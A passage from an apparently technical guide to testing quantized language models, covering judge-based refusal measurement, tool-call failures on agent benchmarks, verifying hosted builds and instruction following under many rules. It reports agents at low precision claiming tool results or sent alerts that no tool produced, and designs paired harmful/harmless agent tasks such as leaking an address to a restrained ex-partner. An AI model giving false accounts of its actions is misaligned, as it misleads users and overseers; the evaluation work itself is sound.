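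2. Sort the prompts into three groups: those where the judge gave the two builds different labels, those where it labelled both replies as refusals, and those where it labelled both as compliant.
3. Have people label every pair in the first group and a random sample from each of the other two. They should not see the build names or the judge's labels, and the order of the replies should be random.
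4. Weight each labelled pair by the number of prompts it represents, then calculate the shift.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each build, using the same weights.

In the invented table of 400 prompts, the judge's labels for the two builds differ on 40, both builds refuse 290 and both comply with 70. Suppose people label all 40, a random 50 of the 290 and a random 25 of the 70. Each labeled pair of replies then counts once in the first group, 290 / 50 = 5.8 times in the second and 70 / 25 = 2.8 times in the third.

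| Judge's labels | Pairs labelled by people | Weight | Refusals lost, by human label | Refusals gained, by human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 40 | 1 | 22 | 8 |
| Both refuse | 50 | 5.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Both comply | 25 | 2.8 | 0 | 1 |

An estimated 22 + 2 × 5.8 = 33.6 refusals were lost and 8 + 5.8 + 2.8 = 16.6 were gained. The corrected shift is (16.6 − 33.6) / 400, or about −4.3 percentage points, compared with −5 from the judge alone.

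The samples from the groups where the judge gave both replies the same label need to be large enough, because each human label in them stands for many prompts. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B replies on which the judge's labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 stood for almost 16 prompts and could move the estimated shift by 2.8 points. The 101 pairs contributed only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points, so most of the estimate comes from a few labels, which explains much of its wide interval. The most useful addition to the study would have been the 100 further pairs that Kaya planned to label from the groups where the judge's labels matched if the judge agreed poorly with the human labels, but did not.

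Kaya was also the only labeller and saw the two replies side by side, which may encourage a labeller to look for contrasts. With two labellers who see the replies separately, a tester can measure how often people disagree. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) is a useful model for reporting the results. A person labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's labels, and the study reports kappa separately for refusal (0.91) and unsafe compliance (0.86), then breaks both down by type of language. A tester of quantized models would also break them down by build.

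Some judges decline to label harmful material. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. Recording a missing label as a refusal would make a build look safer than it is. The tester should count missing labels separately for each build and have a person label those replies. If there are too many to label by hand, the judge is unsuitable for those prompts.

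## Measuring tool use: calls, recovery and final success

A program can check much of tool use without a judge, including whether a tool exists, whether the arguments fit the tool's description and whether a database ends up in the right state. Deciding what to count is harder, because an agent (a model that uses tools over several steps) can make a mistake, read the error message and still finish the task. Its final score may therefore stay the same while its individual steps get worse.

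### What to check in a tool call

| Part | What to record | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | Calls the task needed, and calls it did not | The agent states the weather without looking it up |
| Which tool | The name, checked against the list the agent received | The agent calls a tool that is not on the list |
| Format | Whether the parser can read the call | A bracket is missing |
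| Arguments | The type and value of each one | The agent passes a word where the tool needs a number |
| Response to an error | Retry, correction, question to the user or surrender | The agent repeats the same failing call |
| Final result | The answer, or the state of the database afterwards | The customer never gets the refund |

A single pass rate combines different kinds of tool-call failure. In an example from *ProQuant* (2026), a prompt asked for the factorial of 5, and the 16-bit model called the factorial function correctly. Three copies quantized to very few bits all failed. One wrote a call that the parser could not read. Another got both the function name and the arguments wrong. The third chose the right function and used a valid format, but passed the word "number" instead of 5. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, could have prevented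 the unreadable call and the wrong function name. It could also have forced the third copy to pass an integer, but could not have ensured that the integer was 5.

Some benchmarks cover only part of the table. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, and notes that the test's functions only return the arguments they receive. Such a test measures how well a model writes a call but not what it does with the result.

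A tester who checks only a quantized model's tool calls can miss most of its loss in accuracy. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization reduced performance on tool use by 1% to 3% but reduced accuracy in realistic applications by 10% to 15%.

### More failed calls, same final score

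The reverse can also happen. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 16-, 8- and 4-bit agents on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The benchmark has a retail domain and a telecom domain with 114 tasks each. They ran each task four times, giving 456 episodes per build and domain. They quantized only the agent, and the same 16-bit model played the customer throughout. An episode succeeds if the database and other checked conditions are correct at the end.

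In the telecom domain, the customer also has tools, such as one that switches airplane mode on and off. The agent cannot use these, so it has to ask the customer to do so. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B.

| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools outside the agent's list | 649 of 3,326 (19.5%) | 1,646 of 4,302 (38.3%) |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 |
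| Episodes with five or more failed calls | 51 | 173 |
| Recovery rate after a failure | 55% | 55% |

The share of calls to tools outside the agent's list nearly doubled, but only three of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 out-of-list calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never tried to use. Almost all the names belonged to real tools on the customer's side, so the agent had confused its role with the customer's. These results fit the earlier explanation that rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close, but Jang and colleagues could not test this directly because they did not record token probabilities.

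One pair of episodes shows how an agent can lose a point. A customer could not send picture messages, and both agents worked out that the phone was using a slow network. The 16-bit agent asked the customer to run the phone's diagnostic tools and solved the problem. The 4-bit agent also got the customer to change the network setting, but it kept trying to run the diagnostic tools itself. After ten failed calls, the benchmark ended the episode and recorded a failure.

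In that episode the 4-bit agent often repeated the same call, and in another it did so ten times in a row. A count of failed calls therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes, so it helps to also report how many episodes had at least one failed call. The increase in Gemma-4-31B did not come from a few stuck episodes, though. It averaged 17.6 percentage points per task and was about as large on tasks where the 16-bit agent made few of these errors as on tasks where it made many.

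### Success under a smaller error budget

τ²-bench allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode. This error budget left the 4-bit agent room to recover from most of its extra failures. To see how much the final score depends on that room, Jang and colleagues calculated success under a budget of K errors:

S(K) = episodes that succeeded with at most K failed calls / all episodes.

S(k) is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k failed calls. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It succeeds on four of them, after 0, 1, 4 and 7 failed calls, and fails the fifth. Then S(10) is 80%, S(5) is 60% and S(2) is 40%. For Gemma-4-31B in telecom, the gap in S(k) between the two builds grew as the limit on failed calls fell.

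| Error budget K | 16-bit score minus 4-bit score (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16.7 |

Reducing the budget from ten to two cost the 16-bit agent about 10 points and the 4-bit agent about 25.

Jang and colleagues calculated these scores from the original logs without rerunning the agents. If an agent doesn't know its budget, a stricter limit would only end the same episodes earlier, so the scores should be close to what a rerun would give. An agent that knew it had two errors left might behave differently.

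The error budget does not fully explain why the score dropped by only 1.3 points. The 4-bit agent used up its budget in 46 episodes, all of which counted as failures, while the 16-bit agent did so in five. If the 4-bit agent would otherwise have succeeded in all 41 extra episodes, its score would have dropped by 9 points. Some of the additional errors probably occurred in episodes the agent would have failed anyway.

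A tester can calculate S(K) from logs that most agent benchmarks already produce, and should choose K to match the deployment. A customer-service system that allows many retries is closer to K = 10, and one that hands over to a person after the second error is closer to K = 2. S(K) counts only the calls that the environment rejected, so it doesn't change if the agent refunds the wrong order with a valid call. For actions that cannot be undone, the tester also needs to compare the successful calls with the ones the task required.

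### Most combinations showed no clear damage

Gemma-4-31B in telecom was the worst of the ten combinations of model and domain. At 4 bits, no combination's final score changed significantly, and the only other significant rise in error rate was for Qwen-3.5-27B in telecom, from 0.26% to 1.21%. The two Qwen-3.6 models showed no clear change in either domain. In retail, the most common error was a customer or order number that did not exist, and no model's error rate changed significantly. No other combination's gap widened by more than 0.2 points when the budget shrank to two. At 8 bits, no error rate changed significantly.

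Other evaluations also often show no clear change in scores after quantization. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three Qwen 3.5 models. The differences ranged from 8.0 points in favour of the 4-bit version to 1.3 points in favour of the 16-bit version, and none was distinguishable from zero.

Jang and colleagues suggest measuring the 16-bit model's error rate first, as an easy way to find models at risk. A high rate shows that the model already makes errors that quantization could worsen, but it poorly predicted how much worse they would get. The smaller Gemma-4 model started at almost the same rate in telecom, 19.3%, and rose only to 23.1%, an increase that was not significant. Qwen-3.5-27B started at a lower rate than Qwen-3.5-9B, yet only the 27B model got clearly worse. The Gemma and Qwen builds used different AWQ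 settings, so part of the difference between the two families may come from the conversion.

The researchers also tried a repair step. When a call failed, the software showed the agent the error and prompted it for a corrected call, up to three times. In the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B, out-of-list calls fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and the final score rose by 5.9 points to 71.3%. The 16-bit version's score rose by 2.2 points, but the data are not enough to establish that the 4-bit build benefited more. If a deployment includes a repair step, testers should include it for both builds and keep the rejected calls in the logs so they can still count them.

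### Which tasks count, and how strictly

Agents also have to recover from tool failures they didn't cause. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested this on twenty order-management tasks with 8-bit and 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each build first attempted every task with no tool failures. Hu then reran each task the build had passed, once for every tool call on the required path, and made that call fail temporarily. The build could recover by repeating the failed call.

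Hu wrote five system prompts, P0 to P4, the last of which consisted of terse commands. With Llama under P4, the same logs supported four different answers. Positive numbers mean the 8-bit build did better.

| Question | Tasks scored | 8-bit minus 4-bit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| How well does each build recover on the tasks it can normally do? | 19 for 8-bit, 10 for 4-bit | −17.5 |
| Which build recovers better on the same tasks? | The 9 that both passed | 0 |
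| How often does a build pass a task normally and then recover from a fault in it? | All 20 | +28.3 |
| How often does it do so if the software accepts only the exact format? | All 20 | −15.0 |

The first figure makes the 4-bit build look better because that build was scored on an easier set of tasks. It had passed only ten tasks when there were no faults, and it recovered every time on those. The 8-bit build had passed 19 and recovered 82.5% of the time on average. On the nine tasks that both had passed, both always recovered. The 8-bit build's failures to recover were all on its other ten, where it recovered about two-thirds of the time. The 4-bit build had failed those ten even without a fault, so its average excluded them.

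The third figure, the full-pipeline score, gives a build zero for every task it failed when there were no faults. The 8-bit build scores 0.825 × 19 / 20, or about 78%, and the 4-bit build scores 1.00 × 10 / 20, or 50%. For someone choosing which build to run, this is the most useful of the first three figures. It doesn't show whether quantization affected recovery, which the matched tasks are meant to test. It can also understate success, because a build might complete a task with a fault after failing it without one.

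The last figure depends on the parser. The prompts asked for a literal amount, but the test software also accepted and evaluated expressions such as 200.0 * 0.5. The 8-bit build relied on this in 30 of its 38 successful recoveries, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit build. When Hu rescored the logs under strict rules, the 8-bit build lost most of its successes and the 4-bit build came out ahead. Strict scoring is appropriate if the software that receives the answer can't evaluate expressions, while tolerant scoring is better for measuring whether the agent reached the right number. Hu did not rerun the models, so the figures do not show whether an agent would have corrected its answer after a rejection.

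The other prompts gave different results again. The table uses tolerant scoring.

| Prompt | Llama, matched tasks | Llama, full pipeline | Qwen, matched tasks | Qwen, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | +20.2 | +27.5 | +8.3 | +33.3 |
| P1 | +3.9 | +5.0 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| P2 | +4.4 | +6.7 | −10.0 | −8.3 |
| P3 | +4.2 | +4.2 | −50.0 | −28.3 |
| P4 | 0 | +28.3 | +35.0 | +17.5 |

Qwen's 4-bit build recovered far better than its 8-bit build under prompt P3, but far worse under P4. Each comparison used ten matched tasks, and both differences were clear when Hu resampled by task. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have been confident about which build recovers better, but the other prompt gives the opposite result.

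In an extreme case, a 3-bit build of Llama recovered in none of 32 attempts under prompt P1, and in 31 of them it reported that the temporary fault was permanent. Under P2 it recovered about three-quarters of the time on the tasks it had passed. The prompts differed in several ways, including their wording about retrying, so the study doesn't show which wording was responsible. It also used only two closely related kinds of task and had no 16-bit baseline. Even so, the result is a reason to test both builds with the system prompt and parser that the deployment will use.

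*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) had a similar scoring problem. The study tested agents that received requests in Polish and used weather tools with English names. In an early version, some correct answers had decimals such as 7.76, so a model that reasoned soundly but rounded an intermediate result failed. Such rounding accounted for 14 of 96 arithmetic failures and made performance appear to collapse between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner changed the numbers, the drop between those precisions was no longer significant.

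Another rule required the final answer as text. The 8-bit version of an 11-billion-parameter model passed two of ten tasks in one arithmetic set under this rule, and nine when Prejzner also accepted correct answers in the wrong data type. On some tasks, any model that used a tool was marked as failing, although the prompt did not prohibit tools. Before comparing builds, a tester can look for such problems by running a known correct solution through the scorer, then reading a sample of failures from each build.

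### The same score by a different route

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, three times each. The models could run Python code, read the output and revise their programs, with a budget of about five runs per problem. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. The table shows how many of the 345 attempts succeeded for three of the models.

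| Model | Build | Solved without running code | Solved after running code | Attempts with a valid tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16-bit | 17 | 10 | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | AWQ | 0 | 25 | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPTQ | 3 | 20 | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 16-bit | 0 | 48 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | AWQ | 0 | 37 | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPTQ | 0 | 38 | 67.0% |
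| Devstral-Small | 16-bit | 13 | 3 | 8.7% |
| Devstral-Small | AWQ | 17 | 4 | 8.4% |
| Devstral-Small | GPTQ | 19 | 0 | 1.2% |

The 7B model solved 27 problems at 16 bits and 25 with AWQ. At 16 bits it solved some of them without running code first, but with AWQ it solved none that way. The system prompt told the models always to test their code, so the AWQ build was arguably following instructions more closely, and the change isn't necessarily damage. The AWQ build also made hardly any more tool calls on average. The change would matter to an operator whose code runner is slow or sometimes unavailable. These results don't show whether the AWQ build can still solve problems without the tool, but rerunning both builds with the tool removed would.

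The finding that accuracy held is less certain than it appears, because the models solved so few problems that the study could have missed a substantial loss. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 48 problems at 16 bits and 37 with AWQ, a fall of nearly a quarter. That difference was significant before the correction but not after it. For the 7B model under AWQ, the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 3.2 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 7.8%.

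At 16 bits, 77% of Devstral's tool calls did not match the required format, which suggests a mismatch between the model and the software rather than an effect of quantization. The GPTQ build tried to use the tool about half as often and almost never succeeded, but its accuracy did not fall because the 16-bit model had gained little from the tool. A tester who sees that many malformed calls in the baseline should fix the template or parser before comparing builds.

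### Tool use from 8 bits down to 2

Prejzner's study covers a wider range of precisions. It tested three models in llama.cpp formats on 67 tasks. The models were Bielik-11B, PLLuM-8B (a Polish adaptation of Llama), and a 7B model made by pruning and distilling the Bielik-11B family's base model. The table gives the share of tasks passed.

| Format | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B | PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
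| Q8_0 | 80.6% | 44.8% | 19.4% |
| Q6_K | 83.6% | 46.3% | 17.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 74.6% | 52.2% | 10.4% |
| Q4_K_M | 53.7% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Q3_K_M | 71.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Q2_K | 4.5% | 14.9% | 1.5% |

All three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. At 3 bits and above, fewer bits did not reliably mean worse results. Bielik-11B did worse at 4 bits than at 3, though the difference was not significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons.

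At 2 bits, 37 of Bielik-11B's 64 failures were answers given at the first step, without any tool call. All but one of these answers stated a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced. The 7B model was more likely to keep going, and at 3 bits it used every step the task allowed in 27 of its 36 failures. A false claim that an alert was sent is worse for a user than an agent that runs out of steps, but a pass rate counts the two failures equally.

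At 8 bits, the 7B model often wrote the tool's name in the wrong field when a task needed a third tool. Software could repair this error, and a single repair attempt after each malformed step raised the model's pass rate from 44.8% to 56.7%, while Bielik-11B's stayed at 80.6%.

The results support Prejzner's advice against running these models below 3 bits for agent work. They are weaker evidence about where other models would collapse, because all three models are Polish-focused and have at most 11 billion parameters. The study also had no 16-bit baseline, and Prejzner made the 7B model's 3- and 2-bit files from an 8-bit file, which can reduce quality further.

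Most of these figures come from one greedy run. When Prejzner tested the 8-bit Bielik-11B at a temperature of 0.7, it passed 49 and 48 tasks with two random seeds but only 8 with a third, so a comparison based on a single sampled run could have been badly wrong.

### Checking an outside host

People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may not know which build they are getting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a model's name does not prove that the host runs the original weights, because the host may have quantized them or changed the prompts. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored seven hosts on transparency and found that the main gaps were in disclosing changes such as quantization and model updates.

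Some developers now publish tests of how well hosted versions of their models call tools. Moonshot AI released its K2 Vendor Verifier because K2's performance was inconsistent across vendors, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the replies with recorded replies from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It checks whether the vendor's model called a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's service and whether each call fits the tool's description.

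The measure for the first check is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the host's calls made on prompts where the official service also made a call. Recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host reproduced. F1 measures agreement with the official service, so a host can score well even if both make the same mistakes.

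vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a failure that someone could easily have blamed on quantization. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls on the test, and the first run of Kimi K2 in vLLM made 218. The prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, the software inserted stray text where earlier messages were empty, and the parser rejected valid calls whose labels had an unexpected form. After fixes to the template, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid, with a precision of 82%, a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 84%. Nobody had changed the model's weights.

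Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not offered in the current request, which Jang and colleagues also counted. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with constrained decoding, which this version of vLLM lacked. If a tester compared a quantized build in vLLM with the official service, errors from the missing safeguard could be mistaken for damage from quantization. A 16-bit baseline in the same runtime avoids this problem, but Kimi K2 Thinking has none because the model is natively 4-bit, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

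Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores that users had reported to wrong decoding settings. The company's newer verifier therefore checks those settings first. It also includes a long mathematics test, meant to expose cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. MiniMax publishes a similar verifier for its own models.

These checks help find a badly configured host, but they don't reliably detect quantization. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies hosted models by the tools they choose, accepted 8-bit builds of two models as equivalent to the originals and had mixed results for the 4-bit builds. Moonshot's checks also don't cover refusal, so a host can pass them all even if its model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original.

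### Harmful tasks and harmless twins

No published test appears to measure whether quantization changes how often agents refuse harmful tasks that take several steps. The studies of quantized agents described above all used harmless tasks. Refusal rates in conversation are a poor substitute for such a test. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found that every leading image-and-text model they tested refused harmful requests less often when it could use tools. The largest relative increase in failures to refuse was 68.7%. They did not compare quantized builds.

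To fill this gap, a tester has to separate an agent's willingness to do harm from its ability to do it. An agent that can no longer write a valid call will complete fewer harmful tasks, which can look like better safety. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, also includes benign tasks for this reason. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example without quantization. When the researchers replaced an agent's explicit safety checks with general reasoning, its refusal rate on harmful AgentHarm tasks fell from 87% to 59%, but its harm score rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. Its performance on benign tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.42, so a loss of ability may partly explain the small rise in harm.

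A stricter design pairs every harmful task with a harmless one. The harmless task should need the same tools, the same number of calls and similar arguments, and differ only in what makes the other task harmful. For example, the harmful task might be to look up a customer's home address and send it to a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away. The harmless task would be to look up the same address and send it to the courier delivering the customer's order. All the tools should be simulated so that no real messages are sent.

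Suppose a baseline and a quantized build each attempt 100 such pairs, with these invented results.

| | Baseline | Quantized build |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 70 | 60 |
| Harmful tasks attempted | 30 | 40 |
| Harmful tasks completed | 24 | 20 |
| Harmless twins completed | 80 | 50 |

The quantized build refuses 10 fewer harmful tasks than the baseline, but it also completes fewer, because its ability, measured on the twins, has fallen from 80% to 50%. A test that counted only completions would therefore rate it as safer. If a repair step restored that ability without affecting refusals, the build would complete 32 of the 40 harmful tasks it attempts, which is more than the baseline completes. The results should also include the number of twins each build refuses, which measures over-refusal.

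An agent may carry out two steps of a harmful task and refuse the third, so the tester should record whether a refusal came before or after the first harmful call. A harmful call that the parser rejects still counts as an attempt. An episode that ends because the agent used up its error budget does not count as a refusal, even though the harmful task remains unfinished.

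## Measuring instruction following as prompts gain more rules

A program can check many instructions without a judge by counting words, searching for a forbidden term or testing whether a reply is valid JSON, a common data format. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, contains 541 prompts with 25 types of these checkable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A program applies the same test to both builds however they word their replies, whereas a judge may make more errors on one build than on the other.

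Judges also become less reliable as rules accumulate. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues scored the same test with a program and with GPT-4o in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). With five rules per prompt, the program found that 57% of replies satisfied all of them, while GPT-4o found 82%. With ten rules, the program found 21% and GPT-4o found 66%. GPT-4o missed more than half of the decline, and it could also miss a difference between two builds.

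The programs that check replies also need to be checked. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, report that a pilot audit changed 8% of their programs' verdicts. A reply can also pass without serving the rule's purpose. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, included a rule requiring code blocks, and 82% of the replies that passed it used empty ones. A tester should therefore read some replies that pass as well as some that fail.

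### Per-rule and all-rules scores

The per-rule score is the share of rules that the replies satisfied. The all-rules score is the share of replies that satisfied every rule in their prompt. Suppose the baseline satisfies each rule 90% of the time and a quantized build 88% of the time, independently of the other rules. The chance of satisfying all eight rules in a prompt is then 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% for the baseline and 0.88⁸ ≈ 36% for the quantized build.

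| Rules in the prompt | All-rules score at 90% per rule | All-rules score at 88% per rule | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 60.0% | 5.6 |
| 8 | 43.0% | 36.0% | 7.1 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 12.9% | 5.6 |

The gap between the two builds' all-rules scores more than triples from one rule to eight, even though quantization lowers the per-rule score by two points however many rules the prompt has. A growing gap in the all-rules score is therefore not evidence that quantization does more damage on complex prompts. Comparing per-rule scores would test for that. By 16 rules, the gap has begun to shrink because few replies from either build still follow every rule.

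The all-rules score still matters to users, who usually need every rule to hold, and it depends on how failures are spread across replies. Suppose two builds each write ten replies to prompts with eight rules, and each breaks eight of the 80 rules. A build that breaks all eight in a single reply has nine perfect replies, while a build that breaks one rule in each of eight replies has only two. A quantized build that sometimes fails to end its reply would tend to break many rules at once.

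Vasileva's results show why neither the per-rule score nor the all-rules score can replace the other. She gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types. With eight rules, the models satisfied 40.7% of individual rules and all eight in 5.7% of replies. If success on each rule were independent, a per-rule score of 40.7% would give an all-rules score below 0.1%.

Part of this discrepancy comes from averaging very different models. With eight rules, per-rule scores ranged from 12% to 80%, and strong models produce far more of the perfect replies than weak ones. Doing the calculation for each model separately and averaging the results gives about 1.5%.

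The remainder suggests that some rules succeed or fail together. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs of rules was only 0.067. But in a simple model where every pair has that correlation (a beta-binomial model), the chance of satisfying all eight rules at 40.7% per rule is about 0.5%, compared with 0.08% if the rules were independent. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the reply, such as the number of sentences.

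Harada and colleagues had more success multiplying the rules' success rates together. This predicted the all-rules score at ten rules to within about two points when they measured the rates in prompts that also had ten rules. When they measured each rule alone, the average error was 34 points. Much of the decline therefore happens because each rule becomes harder to satisfy alongside others.

### How far models decline without deliberate quantization

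The table shows how steeply the per-rule scores of four of Vasileva's models declined.

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 56.8% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 36.3% |

Across all 15 models, each added rule reduced the per-rule score to about 92% of its previous value. The all-rules score fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5 and at four or fewer for most other models.

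DeepSeek's steep decline was partly due to a limit on output length. In a control test with a larger limit, the model kept 88% of its per-rule score with each added rule, compared with 73% before. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. A quantized build that writes longer replies could hit the limit more often and appear to follow fewer rules.

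The kind of rule matters as much as the number. Across all of Vasileva's prompts, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but produced the required number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. In a coding test by Harada and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code within a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

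A model can handle many more rules when they are very simple. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about half as many when the text was packed as densely as possible with words to replace. A slope from one published study is therefore a poor baseline for a different set of rules.

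Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models with 10 to 160 rules, written as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. By 80 rules, no model produced perfect replies in any format. The rules appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's message. At 160 rules, the choice between the two helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. Both builds should therefore receive the rules in the format and place that the deployment will use. (Some of these slopes may already include quantization. Eliav ran the two Qwen models in Ollama, where ordinary model names can refer to 4-bit copies.)

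### What quantization adds

In *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (IJCAI 2025), Lee, Park and colleagues tested four quantization methods on models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using 13 datasets, including IFEval. The table shows the change in IFEval score, in points, relative to the 16-bit model. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two GPTQ tools.

| Model | 16-bit score | FP8 | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ |
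|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.6 | +1.6 | −16.0 | −10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | −0.9 | −2.1, −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5 | +0.3 | −2.2, −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.2 | −3.7 | −3.3 | −28.7 |

The 1B model lost a lot at 4 bits, but the AWQ build of the 405B model lost the most. That build stayed within 1.4 points of the 16-bit scores on the five other tests in the same group, so those tests did not reveal the loss. Lee and colleagues did not run the 16-bit 405B model themselves, but this hardly affects the conclusion because the FP8 and GPTQ builds also scored about 25 points higher than the AWQ build. The cause is unclear, and a fault in the chat template or the software could produce the same pattern.

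An 8-bit build can also perform poorly. With one GPTQ tool, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B lost 8.8 points, while the 4-bit version lost 2.8. Mekala and colleagues had a similar problem with the default 8-bit GPTQ settings on the same model and solved it by adding SmoothQuant. When an 8-bit control shifts this much, the conversion is worth checking along with the serving settings.

Most other results on IFEval show small differences. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) tested llama.cpp formats on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that format details matter more than the number of bits. Q4_K_S scored 80.3, Q8_0 78.8 and Q6_K 77.6. But if two builds disagree on 10% of 541 prompts, chance can easily produce a gap of 2.7 points, so these scores don't establish a ranking. They are also far above the 50.1 that Lee and colleagues report for the same model at 16 bits, which shows how much the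 setup affects the score. The chat template is one possible reason. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), a repair step restored the instruction following of a 2-bit Phi-4-mini when prompts used the chat template, but not when they used a plain completion format.

*ACE-Compression* (2026) found that 4-bit builds mostly stayed close to their 16-bit originals on both scores. A 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B had an all-rules score of 72.1%, compared with 71.7% for the original, a difference of two prompts. Rounding the KV cache did more damage in tests by Xu and colleagues, where an 8-bit cache lowered the same model's score from 69.5 to 59.9. *ACE-Compression* proposes that compression weakens a model's ability to coordinate several rules before it erases the ability to follow single ones. The same pattern could also appear if each rule became slightly harder to follow, because the all-rules score would then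 fall faster than the per-rule score.

IFEval can't isolate the effect of adding rules because it has at most three per prompt, and prompts with more rules also set different tasks. Mekala and colleagues' story-writing test comes closer, because it varies both the models' numerical precision and the number of rules. Five models wrote 50 stories at each of three levels, with up to 39 rules, and GPT-4o judged compliance with every rule. On average, FP8 lost 1.8 points and NF4 lost 1.0, while 4-bit AWQ gained 0.3 and 4-bit GPTQ gained 0.8. FP8's loss is surprising because it was among the best formats on the other tasks.

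Mekala and colleagues report that FP8 and NF4 quantization impaired instruction following more as the number of rules grew, but their statistical model provides little evidence of this. With NF4, the odds of satisfying a rule were about 11% lower than at 16 bits at both the lowest and the highest level. With FP8, the odds were 3% lower at the lowest level and 13% lower at the highest, but a difference that large between levels could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The losses were statistically significant at the highest level (39 rules) but not at the lowest, though the highest level includes more than four times as many rule checks, which makes smaller effects detectable.

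The results are even less certain because the judge was GPT-4o, which overcounted perfect replies in Harada and colleagues' test. The statistical model also treats every rule in a story as a separate observation, which exaggerates the certainty if rules fail together. A similar choice changed the result when Anand and Chattaraj tested whether rewriting prompts to make the rules clearer helped Claude Sonnet. The apparent effect had a p-value of 0.03 when they treated all replies as independent, but 0.49 when they allowed for replies that shared a set of rules.

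It is therefore still unclear whether quantization makes the decline steeper. The clearest losses, in the 1B model and the 405B AWQ build, appeared on prompts with three rules or fewer.

### A test that varies only the number of rules

To measure directly how quantization interacts with the number of rules, a tester can give the original and quantized models the same requests with 1, 4, 8 and 16 rules. The longer prompts should include all the rules from the shorter ones, so that the tester can track compliance with each rule as others are added. The tester should also test every rule alone, because compliance might fall on longer prompts if the added rules are harder.

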